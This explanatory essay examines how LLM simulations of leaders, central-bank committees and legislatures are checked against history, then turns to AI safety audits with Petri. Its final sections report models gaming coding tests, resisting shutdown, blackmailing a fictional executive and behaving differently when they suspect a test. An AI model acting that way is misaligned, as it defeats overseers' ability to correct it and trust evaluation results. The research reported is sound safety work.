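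They tested in two ways whether the simulation relied on remembered history. First, they trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of a false history in which the First World War never happened. The simulated war still broke out in all seven runs, which they took as a sign that the simulation does not depend on remembered facts. But GPT-3.5 had matched the real declarations of war so poorly before this training that there was little sign it was relying on memory. So few examples may also not be enough to override what a model has learned from vast amounts of text about the war.

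Second, they restored the real names and told the models to replicate history. All three then scored 97.4 on alliances and 100 on mobilisation, and their runs looked much more alike than the disguised ones. This shows that the models had learned the war's history well and that GPT-4 was not just reciting it in the disguised runs. But the experiment changed both the names and the instructions, so GPT-4 may still have recognised the disguised war. Runs with real names and the original instructions would have separated the effects of the two changes.

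Memory lowered GPT-4's score for declarations of war from 54.6 to 14.2 when the model tried to replicate history. The other two models' scores rose slightly but stayed below 20. All three models listed declarations from the whole war instead of its first weeks. A low back-test score therefore doesn't prove that a model has forgotten the event.

The people who write the prompt can also let their knowledge of the outcome shape it. In the profile of the United States, the country's policy is "Keep safe and keep rich" and it has no need of an unprofitable war. Someone writing in June 1914 might have said much the same, but might have given more space to disputes that turned out not to matter. A writer who knows the outcome can easily select the facts that lead to it, and disguising the names does not remove this bias.

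### The Cuban Missile Crisis, scored as text

In *From Script to Stage*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated the thirteen days of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis with models playing the United States and the Soviet Union. Their main aim was to automate the design of social simulations. One model writes a script with a storyline and variables, others review it, and the software then creates the actors. Guo and colleagues describe the system as a research tool, not a predictive engine.

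They compared the simulated decisions with the historical ones in two ways. Sentence-BERT is a program that converts a sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with related meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually measure the similarity of two lists, a and b, by the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The second judge was a language model, GPT-5 mini, which rated how similar the decisions were. Guo and colleagues also forced the simulated Kennedy to take a hard line, and tested actors with less background information:

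| Version | Sentence-BERT | GPT-5 mini | How the crisis ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.5 | 72.5 | Peacefully, with tense relations |
| Hardline Kennedy | 50.9 | 66.3 | Limited armed conflict |
| Actors without expert knowledge or emotions | – | 63.2 | Not given |
| Actors with only a name and role | – | 42.1 | Not given |

The hardline version ended in fighting between two nuclear powers, yet its score fell by only 3 points on one measure and 6 on the other. It scored higher than the version in which the actors merely lacked expert knowledge and simulated emotions. The scores barely reflect whether the crisis ended in fighting, which is the most important fact for anyone studying it.

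A text-similarity score between a simulated decision and the historical record partly reflects their shared topic. "Kennedy orders an air strike on the missile sites in Cuba" and "Kennedy rejects an air strike on the missile sites in Cuba" share nearly every word but describe opposite decisions. Comparing each simulated decision with the record for the wrong day can reveal this problem. If the simulated decision for 20 October, when Kennedy chose a naval blockade, matches the record for 27 October almost as well as the record for 20 October, the score mostly reflects that both texts are about the crisis. It would be better to have coders who don't know the source of each decision record who acted, against whom, by what means, and whether anyone used force.

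The procedure for the standard run also called for a "correction event" to bring the simulation back if it departed from the storyline. Guo and colleagues kept adjusting their inputs after seeing results, and they did not try to disguise the crisis. For these reasons, the match with history is a result of calibration rather than a test of the simulation.

### Comparing a simulation with many past crises

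Researchers can also compare a simulation with many past crises instead of one. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, the study of American pressure on Greenland, does this with the International Crisis Behavior data, a collection of coded records of past crises. As a next step, it recommends having policy students or experts play the same roles, choosing from the same eight actions.

A comparison of this kind has to count the same thing on both sides. In the Greenland games, 10.7 per cent of moves escalated under the neutral prompt. Each game had six players and five rounds, so if moves were independent, the share of games with at least one escalatory move would be

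1 − (1 − 0.107)^30 ≈ 0.97

The same simulation can look peaceful next to a figure for individual moves and very aggressive next to a figure for whole crises.

Crisis catalogues also include only disputes that became crises, while a simulation may begin with a dispute that could either become one or fade away. Few of the catalogued cases resemble an alliance's strongest member pressing another member for territory. Even if the simulated rate of escalation matched the historical average, it would be weak evidence that Denmark would behave as its AI-played version does.

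### Hiding the ending from the model

Training-data leakage affects any back-test on events that a model's training data could cover. It is easiest to spot when a model repeats text word for word. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem in a well-known test, which a model has very likely memorised if it is given only "Jerica is" and continues with "twice Louis' age". In a back-test on the Cuban missile crisis, leakage can help a model without it repeating any text, because it only needs to have learned that the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles.

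*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), which deals with company forecasts, separates whether the model has learned the outcome from whether it uses that knowledge in its forecast. A wargame designer could test both by asking the model how each of several dozen crises ended, then checking whether its simulated leaders come closest to history in the crises whose outcomes it recalls best. If they do, leakage is a likely explanation, though well-known crises may also be easier to predict.

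Changing the names is the easiest remedy, and financial researchers use it too. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes tests of whether "blindfolded" models can still trade when the dates and the assets' identities are hidden. But the other facts can identify the event, as they probably do in WarAgent.

Researchers should therefore measure how often the model sees through the disguise, by showing it the briefing and asking which event it describes. Suppose it recognises half of the crises and always gives the historical decision when it does. If r is the share it recognises and a is its accuracy on the rest,

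observed accuracy = r + (1 − r) × a

An observed accuracy of 70 per cent would then mean that the model is right about only 40 per cent of the crises it does not recognise. Researchers could report that figure separately, but the unrecognised crises will tend to be obscure, and an event may influence a model even if the model cannot name it. WarAgent's two memory checks do not give a recognition rate.

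Altering the details of a historical crisis makes the model less likely to recognise it, but the more researchers alter, the less they know about how the real leader would have responded. If they move the Soviet missiles from Cuba to an island 3,000 kilometres from the American coast, the model may no longer recognise the 1962 crisis. But Kennedy might have responded differently to missiles that far away, so his actual decision is no longer a fair standard.

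A third remedy is to train a model only on text written before the crisis. A model trained on nothing written after June 1914, for example, would contain no information about the war. But there is much less text from earlier periods, so the model will probably be weaker and follow instructions less well. Training it further on modern examples of good answers may then reintroduce later knowledge. Developers also have to date every document correctly, because a single collection of old letters with a modern introduction can reveal the outcome.

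The fourth remedy is to test the model on events that happened after its training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends. This is the strongest remedy, especially if researchers publish or seal the forecast before the event. But a new model has few crises to test it on, and developers may replace it while researchers wait for more. Developers also give only approximate cut-off dates, and a model with web access can look up what happened.

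Cut-off dates also offer a way to estimate leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) assumes that a model's real forecasting ability changes gradually over time, while its memory of outcomes stops at the cut-off. A sudden rise in errors at that date is therefore a sign of leakage. If a model gets 30 per cent of events wrong just before the cut-off and 45 per cent wrong just after it, leakage accounts for about 15 percentage points of its accuracy just before that date. The method can underestimate leakage, for instance when an outcome was almost settled before the cut-off. It also needs many similar events on both sides of the date, so it might work for routine diplomatic decisions but will not work for major crises.

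Leakage should not affect the difference between two personas, such as a cautious and a reckless version of a leader, if both benefit equally from the model's knowledge of the outcome. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) relies on similar reasoning to compare older and younger personas forecasting the inflation of 2021, but notes that words in one persona may lead the model to draw on texts that also discuss the outcome. A persona that describes a leader "haunted by the failure to stop an earlier invasion" could point the model to a particular crisis, while a blander persona would not.

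### What a single outcome can show

Suppose the true chance of war in October 1962 was one in three. An accurate simulation would then end in war in about 33 of 100 runs. A simulation that always ended peacefully would match history more often, but it would wrongly imply that there was no risk of war. Scoring each run by how closely it matches what happened therefore rewards overconfidence whenever the more likely outcome occurred.

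One outcome also does little to separate rival simulations. Suppose one gives peace a 60 per cent chance and another gives it 95 per cent, and that analysts initially think each equally likely to be right. After a peaceful ending, the probability that the second is right rises only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 0.61

Analysts can't tell from one crisis whether a stated 30 per cent risk of war is accurate. They need many crises with a similar stated risk, so they can check whether about three in ten end in war.

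Counting the separate decisions in a crisis helps less than it seems to. Guo and colleagues list events on ten dates during the missile crisis, but once Kennedy had chosen a blockade, several later decisions followed from it. A simulation that gets the blockade right will tend to get those right as well, and one that orders an air strike will be wrong about nearly everything afterwards. If ρ is the correlation between how well a simulation does on any two decisions in the same crisis, n decisions are worth roughly

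n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ten decisions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Declarations of war in 1914 had a similar connection, since alliances drew one country in after another. Repeated runs don't solve this problem either, because seven runs of the First World War are still a test on one war.

Researchers can limit the effect of an early mistake by giving the model the real record up to each date and asking only for the next decision. They should compare the model's predictions with a baseline that repeats the last decision. Governments often continue their existing policies, so a model could score well by predicting no change, without anticipating any of the turning points.

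### How many crises are enough?

Suppose researchers collect independent crises, each with three possible decisions, and count how often the simulation's most common choice was the real one. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. They want to know whether the simulation does better, and they accept a 5 per cent risk of being fooled by luck. If its true accuracy is 60 per cent, the number of crises that gives them an 80 per cent chance of detecting this is about

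n = [(1.645 × √(1/3 × 2/3) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 1/3)]² ≈ 20

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. This formula is approximate, but an exact calculation shows that with 20 crises the simulation must get at least 11 right, and would do so 76 per cent of the time. With 23 crises it must get at least 12 right, and would do so 84 per cent of the time. With eight, the number of conflicts in Green's extended study, it must get at least six right, and would do so only 32 per cent of the time.

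Beating random guesses is a low standard, so a simulation should also be compared with a simple rule such as "the government will avoid using force". If the rule is right half the time, researchers need about 150 crises to show that a simulation with 60 per cent accuracy is better. They should choose the crises by a fixed criterion before running the simulation, and include minor ones that died down. Otherwise they will tend to pick famous crises, which also appear most often in a model's training data.

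No single leader has faced 20 comparable crises, so researchers would have to pool cases from many leaders and countries. A good result would then support a general method of building opponents, such as a certain kind of persona prompt used with a certain model, but it would not show that the method works for one particular president, who may be harder to predict than the average leader in the sample. Bodies that vote hundreds of times a year leave records long enough to test the method on each member separately.

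## Can simulated institutions be tested against their voting records?

A court, a parliament or a central bank's committee makes similar decisions many times a year. Fixed rules determine who votes and how many votes a proposal needs. The institution publishes the result, and often each member's vote, so researchers can simulate the members, hold a vote and compare it with the real one.

Several teams have tested simulations of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the US Federal Reserve's main interest rate, against its voting records. Its twelve voting members, seven governors and five presidents of regional Reserve Banks, meet eight times a year and decide by majority vote (*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision*, 2025). They hold the rate, or raise or cut it, usually in steps of a quarter of a percentage point. The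 Federal Reserve names any dissenters at once and releases meeting transcripts about five years later.

### How the simulated committees work

*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) replayed the Federal Reserve's eight interest-rate meetings of 2018 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now obsolete. It simulated five voting members by name, using each person's career, past speeches and personality. An economist agent read the Federal Reserve's reports on the economy and proposed three options: a rise, a cut and no change. The members read the same reports, formed private views and shared them. Each then spoke three times in a debate. After a legal expert had commented on the options, the members voted.

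*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used the larger GPT-4o and simulated types of member instead of named people. It sorted past members into three groups by traits such as region, years of service and preference for high rates, and created one agent for each group. An analyst agent used the prices of futures contracts to estimate how likely traders thought a rate change was. An economist agent then proposed three options, and the three member agents studied the data, debated and voted. In the most accurate version, the agents had to limit each step of their reasoning to a draft of at most 30 words.

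### What 93.75 per cent means

That version of FedSight predicted 93.75 per cent of the decisions in 2023 and 2024, which is 15 out of 16. It always got the direction right, and its one mistake was a quarter-point error in the size of a change. The committee left the rate alone nine times, raised it four times and cut it three times. The scores of the two simple rules below follow from those decisions:

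| Method | Exact decision right | Direction right |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 9 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Repeat the last decision | 10 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Linear regression | – | 5 of 16 |
| Random forest | – | 10 of 16 |
| FedSight, best version | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Other forecasters, just before the meeting | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Kalshi traders, the day before | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

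Hou and colleagues chose a linear regression and a random forest as baselines for these meetings. Both predict the direction of the decision less accurately than a forecast that repeats the last decision, so beating them shows little.

Market expectations are a much harder baseline to beat. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) found in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* that traders on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, had favored the correct outcome on the day before every Federal Reserve meeting since 2022. Angelo (2026) reports in *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* that other forecasters missed only the half-point cut of September 2024.

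FedSight therefore did about as well as the market, whose expectations were among its inputs. It predicted the direction correctly at all four meetings where the committee changed course. A forecast that repeats the last decision always misses such changes, but traders also predicted all four. To test whether the simulated debate adds anything, Hou and colleagues could run the system without the futures prices, or let the analyst agent make the forecast alone.

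Sixteen meetings are also a small sample, and getting 15 right is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 70 to nearly 100 per cent. The other two versions of FedSight each got 14 right, only one fewer than the best version.

MiniFed got six of its eight meetings right. The committee raised the rate at every second meeting in 2018, so always predicting no change would have scored four, and repeating the last decision would have scored zero. But the chair held press conferences after every second meeting that year, and the committee raised the rate only at those meetings. Anyone who had noticed this habit could have predicted all eight decisions from the calendar. A fair baseline should include patterns like this that are common knowledge among people who follow the institution.

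### Did the models already know the decisions?

Seok and colleagues suspected that training-data leakage might have helped MiniFed. They asked the model what car dealers around Cleveland had said about demand in late summer 2018, a detail from a Federal Reserve report, and it answered correctly. They then told it to forget everything about the September 2018 meeting, and it gave mostly wrong answers. But an instruction in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may only have been acting as if it had forgotten.

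The prompts may also have contained some of the answers. The sample persona for the chair, Jerome Powell, at the May 2018 meeting includes the line "Viewpoint: Keep interest rates unchanged", which is how he voted.

Hou and colleagues argue that FedSight reasons from current data instead of recalling outcomes, but they did not test this. If their version of GPT-4o had a training cut-off of October 2023, as another team reports for the model it used, ten of the sixteen meetings came after it. A rule that simply repeats the previous decision gets the direction right at nine of those ten. The meetings that best distinguish FedSight from this rule are the four with a change of course, and three of them came before that cut-off, so the model's training data could have included their outcomes.

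The other team, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), ran a much larger test in *FOMC In Silico*, using GPT-4o to simulate 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. They built an agent for every voting member from biographies and policy leanings, and gave each agent the economic data available at the time. Before each meeting, they reset the interest rate to its real value so that one mistake could not affect later forecasts.

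The simulated committee got the direction right at 198 of the 218 meetings, or 91 per cent, while always predicting no change would have been right at 66 per cent. At the 74 meetings where the real committee changed the rate, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time. This is far better than any available result for simulated leaders in a crisis.

Kazinnik and Sinclair also asked GPT-4o to state each decision from memory alone, and it gave the correct rate change for 97 per cent of the meetings. They argue that the simulation did not depend on this recall, because nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcomes the model could recall, and its average error was nearly the same before and after the training cut-off.

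The errors at well-remembered meetings do suggest that the model was not just reciting the record. The comparison across the cut-off is weaker evidence, because the later meetings were easier. The average errors below are in hundredths of a percentage point, and the figures for no change follow from the paper's totals and the committee's published decisions:

| | 196 meetings before the cut-off | 22 meetings after it |
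|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Always predict no change | 13.1 | 8.0 |

The simulation was clearly better than the simple rule before the cut-off and slightly worse after it. The results for direction are similar. The simulated committee was right at 18 of the 23 meetings from September 2023 to June 2026. Always predicting no change would have been right 17 times, and repeating the last decision would have been right 18 times.

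This does not prove that memory produced the earlier success. The committee changed the rate at only six of the 22 later meetings, which favours a rule that predicts no change. The simulation can also lose accuracy by predicting, say, 3.65 per cent when the rate stays at 3.625. But the meetings the model cannot have memorised provide no evidence that it beats a simple rule.

Kazinnik and Sinclair have started recording forecasts in advance, which is a stronger test. In April 2026 they forecast a rate cut that month and a rise in June, but the committee left the rate unchanged both times. They later corrected the software, and the new version gets both meetings right, but by then the outcomes were known. They planned to publish each forecast before the meeting, alongside the prediction markets' forecasts, starting in July 2026.

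### Right decisions from the wrong votes

A simulated committee can reach the right decision even if its members vote differently from the real ones. Suppose the real members vote 7 to 5 for a rise. If five of the seven supporters and all five opponents switch sides in the simulation, the result is still 7 to 5 for a rise, but ten of the twelve votes are wrong.

MiniFed compared each simulated member's votes with the real member's, and 26 of 40 (65 per cent) matched. In every meeting, all five real members voted the same way. Assigning the simulated majority's decision to every member would have matched 30 of the 40 votes, so giving the agents individual personalities made the predictions for individuals worse. The count also includes votes by William Dudley at all eight meetings, though the real Dudley retired in June 2018.

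FedSight's "agent accuracy" of 90 per cent is the share of simulated votes that matched the committee's decision. It does not measure accuracy on individual members' votes, because the three agents represent types and have no real votes to match. About 10 per cent of the simulated votes went against the real decision, whereas the real members dissented only twice in the roughly 190 votes they cast over those two years, or about 1 per cent of the time.

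Because dissent is so rare, a high score for individual votes can hide a complete failure to predict it. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the committee voted 10 to 2 in October 2026 to leave the rate unchanged, with Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack preferring a rise. A model that predicted no dissent would have got 10 of the 12 votes right. A model that predicted dissents by Hammack and Lorie Logan would also have got 10 right, although it would have identified one of the two dissenters. Researchers should report how many of the predicted dissents occurred and how many of the real dissents the model predicted.

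Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent so that simulated members would dissent about as often as real ones have historically. The overall rate is therefore a result of calibration, but researchers can still check who dissents and why. In April 2026 Stephen Miran wanted a cut, while Hammack, Logan and Neel Kashkari objected to the statement's hint that cuts were coming. The simulation correctly had Miran favouring lower rates and Hammack and Logan favouring higher ones, but it wrongly had Kashkari leaning towards a cut. It also could not have reproduced the three members' objection, because simulated members vote only on the rate, not on the wording of the statement.

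Cook's dissent in October was her first since she joined the board in 2022. Gioino quotes Laura Ullrich, a former Richmond Fed economist, who was more surprised by Cook's dissent than by Hammack's because she had heard Hammack set out her views at a conference two weeks earlier. Predicting Hammack's vote would have shown that a simulation could follow recent speeches, but predicting Cook's would have been more impressive because the simulation would have had to depart from her voting record.

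### Does the debate matter?

The simulated debates seem to contribute little to the forecasts, though they are the most lifelike part of these systems. When Kazinnik and Sinclair used a mathematical voting rule to combine the members' initial opinions without any discussion, the forecast direction was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the full meeting. Discussion mainly produced agreement. Removing either the chair's opening remarks or the round in which members assess the economy raised dissent by roughly 40 per cent but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

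So a correct decision does not show that the simulated members argue or persuade one another as the real ones do. Hou and colleagues compared FedSight's written statements with the official ones, but they used the same kind of text-similarity score that barely changed when war broke out in the simulated Cuban missile crisis. The version of FedSight that made the most accurate decisions did not produce the statements most similar to the official ones.

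The transcripts allow a better test of process validity. Researchers could list the reasons each member gave in a real meeting, such as weak hiring in her district or fear of rising inflation expectations. People who don't know which list is real could then try to match the simulated member's reasons to one of several real members. If they match the simulated Loretta Mester to the real one no more often than chance, the agent doesn't reproduce her reasoning, even if it votes as she did. The older transcripts may be in the model's training data, so this test is also best done with newly released ones.

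### Legislatures and courts

Legislatures offer far more votes. *Political Actor Agent* (2024) simulates legislators and predicts whether each will vote for, vote against or abstain. It builds each profile from 20 of the person's earlier votes and tests it on later ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it beat the earlier prediction methods in the comparison, however the researchers divided the votes between building and testing. Chronological order keeps later votes out of the profiles, but the language model's training text may still include them.

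The natural baseline is to predict that every member votes with their party. Suppose a government party has 52 of the 100 seats and three of its members rebel, so a bill fails 49 to 51. The baseline gets 97 of the 100 votes right but wrongly predicts that the bill will pass. A model that identified two of the three rebels would get 99 votes right but predict a 50–50 tie, so even near-perfect accuracy on individuals does not guarantee the right outcome in a close vote. The score on rebels and on close votes is therefore more informative than the score on all votes.

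*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* deals with members who belong to both a national party and a European political group. The two sometimes disagree, so a simulation should be compared with both party lines. The baseline must also use only party positions known before the vote, or it uses information that the simulation doesn't have.

Seok and colleagues mention an earlier simulation of the US Supreme Court, *Blind Judgement* (2023), in which agents playing the justices voted on real cases. They describe its results as less satisfying than those of current research and blame the weaker models of the time. Any such simulation needs to be compared with a baseline above 50 per cent, because the court reverses the lower court in roughly two thirds of the cases it hears, and always predicting a reversal would therefore beat a coin toss.

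In councils such as the UN Security Council, diplomats often amend or withdraw a draft resolution they expect to fail, so most drafts that reach a vote pass. A simulated council that approves everything could therefore score well against the voting record but be useless for predicting which drafts will reach a vote.

### What does not carry over to an adversary government

Traders can predict the Federal Reserve partly because its officials give speeches, publish forecasts and try not to surprise markets. FedSight and MiniFed also had only to choose among a rate rise, a cut and no change on a known date. A government planning a blockade may hide its intentions and try to surprise its opponents. It also has no reason to publish a timetable or a list of options, so analysts would have to predict when it will decide and what it will consider.

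The simulated committee members also saw much the same economic data as the real ones. But analysts rarely know what a foreign leader's intelligence services and generals have told him, so their simulation may give the wrong answer because they gave it the wrong facts. A ruling council that meets in secret and announces every decision as unanimous also leaves no individual votes to check a simulation against.

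A simulation that predicts routine decisions well may still fail in a crisis. Nine of the twelve largest errors in *FOMC In Silico* came at meetings where the committee moved the rate by at least half a point. One was the emergency cut of March 2020, which the simulation predicted at only about a third of its actual size. A planner would care most about such decisions, but they carry little weight in an average over hundreds of ordinary meetings.

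Kazinnik and Sinclair then use their simulated committee to study questions that can't be answered from the voting record. In one experiment, a president secretly makes the chair propose a rate one percentage point below the current one. The other members reject the proposal and the outcome barely changes. But under the software's rules, the median member's preferred rate applies when a proposal fails. The result therefore depends on everyone respecting those rules, whereas in many governments the leader could dismiss the members who voted against him.

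Even an institution with stable rules can change them. Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, announced that policymakers would use some meetings to discuss strategy without deciding on rates. Researchers can adjust a simulation after a public announcement like this, but they may not find out when an adversary moves a decision from its cabinet to a few advisers.

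An adversary can also exploit a forecast. If it learns that analysts expect it to back down whenever a second carrier group arrives, it can strike after the carriers arrive, while the other side is off guard. The analysts' model can then fail, even if it was right about every earlier crisis.

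## How are simulated people and counterparties checked in AI safety evaluations?

AI developers also use simulated people, mostly to test an AI system before releasing it. One model plays a customer, a colleague, a person in distress or a criminal, and researchers observe how the tested model responds. Most of these roles are easier to check than that of a foreign leader, because developers can compare the simulated conversations with records of millions of conversations with real users.

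Wargame organisers study what the simulated opponent does, whereas safety researchers study how the model being tested responds to a simulated person or counterparty. That response depends partly on who the other party appears to be. If a simulated customer never gets angry, the test cannot reveal that an agent lies to angry customers. A simulated executive whose emails read like a film script may provoke behaviour that no real executive would.

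Some findings hold even when the simulation is poor. If a model helps a clumsily simulated criminal, the transcript proves that the model can do this. But a claim that it helps in 2 per cent of conversations with criminals, or that it never helps, is reliable only if the simulated criminals act like real ones.

### How Petri divides the work

Petri is an open-source testing tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in October 2025. It uses three models. The target is the model being tested, the auditor plays everyone and everything around it, and the judge scores the result.

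A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to create and the behaviour to look for. The auditor makes a plan and writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation. It then invents tools for the target and sends it messages as the user. When the target uses a tool, for example to open a file, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try a different approach. Afterwards, the judge scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and researchers read the most worrying transcripts themselves.

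Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions, and has since used it to assess every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. It has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see the tool's results as independent of any AI company.

The auditor does not try to behave like an average user. Some seed instructions tell it to try different wording if the target behaves well and to stop once the target misbehaves, so the rate of misbehaviour depends partly on how hard the auditor pushes. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds that absolute scores depend on how many seed instructions could provoke a behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

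An early experiment with Petri showed how a scenario can shape an evaluation's result. The auditor placed target models in invented companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the companies' files. Some targets tried to report the company even when the "wrongdoing" was dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that the models were responding to narrative patterns more than to harm.

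### Telling audits from real conversations

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how closely Petri's audits resemble real use. They showed a judge model an audit transcript beside a real one and asked which was more likely to be a test. They repeated this with many real transcripts and calculated

realism win rate = (pairs in which the judge takes the audit for the real conversation) / (all pairs)

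A judge that could not tell them apart would have to guess, which would give a rate of 50 per cent.

The main experiment concerned reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task. In five scenarios, the auditor played a programmer who asked the target to fix some code so that it passed a test, and told it not to change the test. No honest fix could pass, and tampering with the test counted as reward hacking. The researchers ran ten audits of each scenario, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. The real transcripts were 25 of Kissane's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

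Standard Petri's win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge failed to identify the audit, was 4.6 per cent. It rose to 32.8 per cent when the researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and code, including a real bug from a widely used plotting program. That closed about 62 per cent of the gap to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although the judge still identified the audit in two out of three pairs. With the real materials, the judge flagged the audit as "too clean" much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated setting to keep track of.

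The win rate also depends on which real transcripts are used for comparison. One person's programming sessions are mostly low-stakes, so a judge can do well by calling the more dramatic transcript a test. Kissane and colleagues found evidence of this habit when they had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real conversations and it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as tests. A simulated criminal could therefore lose nearly every comparison even if it behaved exactly like a real one. For a harmful scenario, the win rate of real harmful conversations would be a fairer standard than 50 per cent.

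In another scenario, the target learned that a newer model was about to replace it and had a chance to stop its own shutdown. Using the real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario with more detail raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the real materials to that version raised it only to 19.3 per cent. Authentic code does little to disguise a situation that itself looks like a test.

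### When realism improves and behaviour does not

Making the audits more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked the programming tests. The most reassuring explanation is that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If so, the older, less realistic audits were also accurate.

But the experiment could easily have missed a real change, because it had only 50 audits of each version. If about half the audits ended in reward hacking, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. Audits of the same scenario also tend to turn out alike, which makes the effective sample smaller. When Kissane and colleagues repeated the test with Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward hacking, the more realistic audits produced slightly more reward hacking, but the margins of error were wide.

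The audits may also have remained too unrealistic to affect behaviour. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might behave differently only when it is at least 99 per cent sure that it is, or is not, in a test. The win rate doesn't measure how sure the target is, because the judge compares two finished transcripts while the target sees a single conversation as it develops.

Making a scenario more realistic could make a target less wary but also give it fewer chances to misbehave, leaving the overall rate of misbehavior unchanged. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several targets took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Its researchers read the transcripts and concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave came later and among more mundane material, so some targets missed them.

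Researchers could help separate these explanations by running the same audits but plainly telling the target that the conversation is a test. If the hacking rate stays the same, awareness of a test probably matters little for this behaviour. If the rate falls, awareness matters, and the similar rates in the two ordinary versions suggest that the target was about equally suspicious in both.

### Attempts to make audits more realistic

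Petri 2.0 introduced two improvements a couple of months before the win rate study. A separate model checked each of the auditor's actions and sent it back for rewriting if it looked implausible, and researchers revised the seed instructions by hand. Together, these changes reduced signs that the target had recognised a test by a median of 47.3 per cent in Claude models. A reduction of that size would take a model that mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of audits down to about 10.5 per cent.

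Anthropic distinguishes cues that come from the environment, such as a tool that contradicts itself, from cues that come from the task, such as giving a model unusual power over people's lives. Researchers can remove the environmental cues, but removing the task cues may also remove the temptation they want to test, which limits how realistic some audits can become.

Imitating users' writing more closely has helped little. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations as examples for sycophancy tests, but its opening messages became hardly any more convincing. In related experiments, a model that had seen many real messages wrote much better openings, raising their win rate in comparisons from 23 to 47 per cent, but the complete audits were as easy to spot as before. The judge mainly cited the harmful subject matter and how neatly the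 simulated users' troubles unfolded. The simulated witnesses in the deposition study had a similar fault, which short excerpts did not reveal.

Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target with its real system prompt inside the software that normally surrounds it. Another technique has the target criticise drafts of the auditor's next action and pick the most realistic one. This roughly tripled the win rate for three of the four models tested, though the rate remained below 50 per cent and the technique cost much more to run. Concerning behaviour rose slightly in two Claude models and fell slightly in GPT-5.5, so greater realism does not affect every model in the same way.

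Kissane and colleagues tried and later abandoned a method in which the auditor went back and rewrote its message whenever the target said it suspected a test. Such remarks became rarer, but the method keeps conversations in which the target doesn't mention any suspicion, and that target may still be suspicious.

### What a model does when it suspects a test

Evaluation awareness means that a tested AI system recognises, or acts as if it recognises, that it is in a test. It can turn an unconvincing simulated person into a source of measurement error. If p is the share of audits that the target recognises, a is how often it misbehaves in those, and b is how often it misbehaves in the rest,

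measured rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose a model recognises 60 per cent of audits, and misbehaves in 10 per cent of both real conversations and the audits it does not recognise. If it misbehaves in only 2 per cent of the audits it recognises, the measured rate across all audits is 5.2 per cent, about half the true rate. If it misbehaves in 20 per cent of the audits it recognises, the measured rate is 16 per cent. Researchers therefore need to know how recognising an audit changes the model's behaviour, as well as how often it happens.

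Most of the concern has been that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reported that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. OpenAI accepts that this awareness has already affected some alignment test results. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

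Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports contrary evidence. Researchers put Gemini in three sets of artificial situations. In one, an AI at a fictional company learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The researchers used a second model to classify how Gemini interpreted the situation, based on Gemini's private reasoning.

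| What Gemini took the situation for | Unethical actions, compared with its overall rate |
|---|---|
| A trap designed to make it break safety rules | Fewer |
| A test of its ethics or safety | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play without real consequences | More |

Across all the cases where Gemini clearly recognised that the situation was artificial, it acted unethically almost as often as it did overall, because the opposite effects in the table roughly cancelled out. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* similarly found that Gemini tends to play along when it notices that a scenario is fictional.

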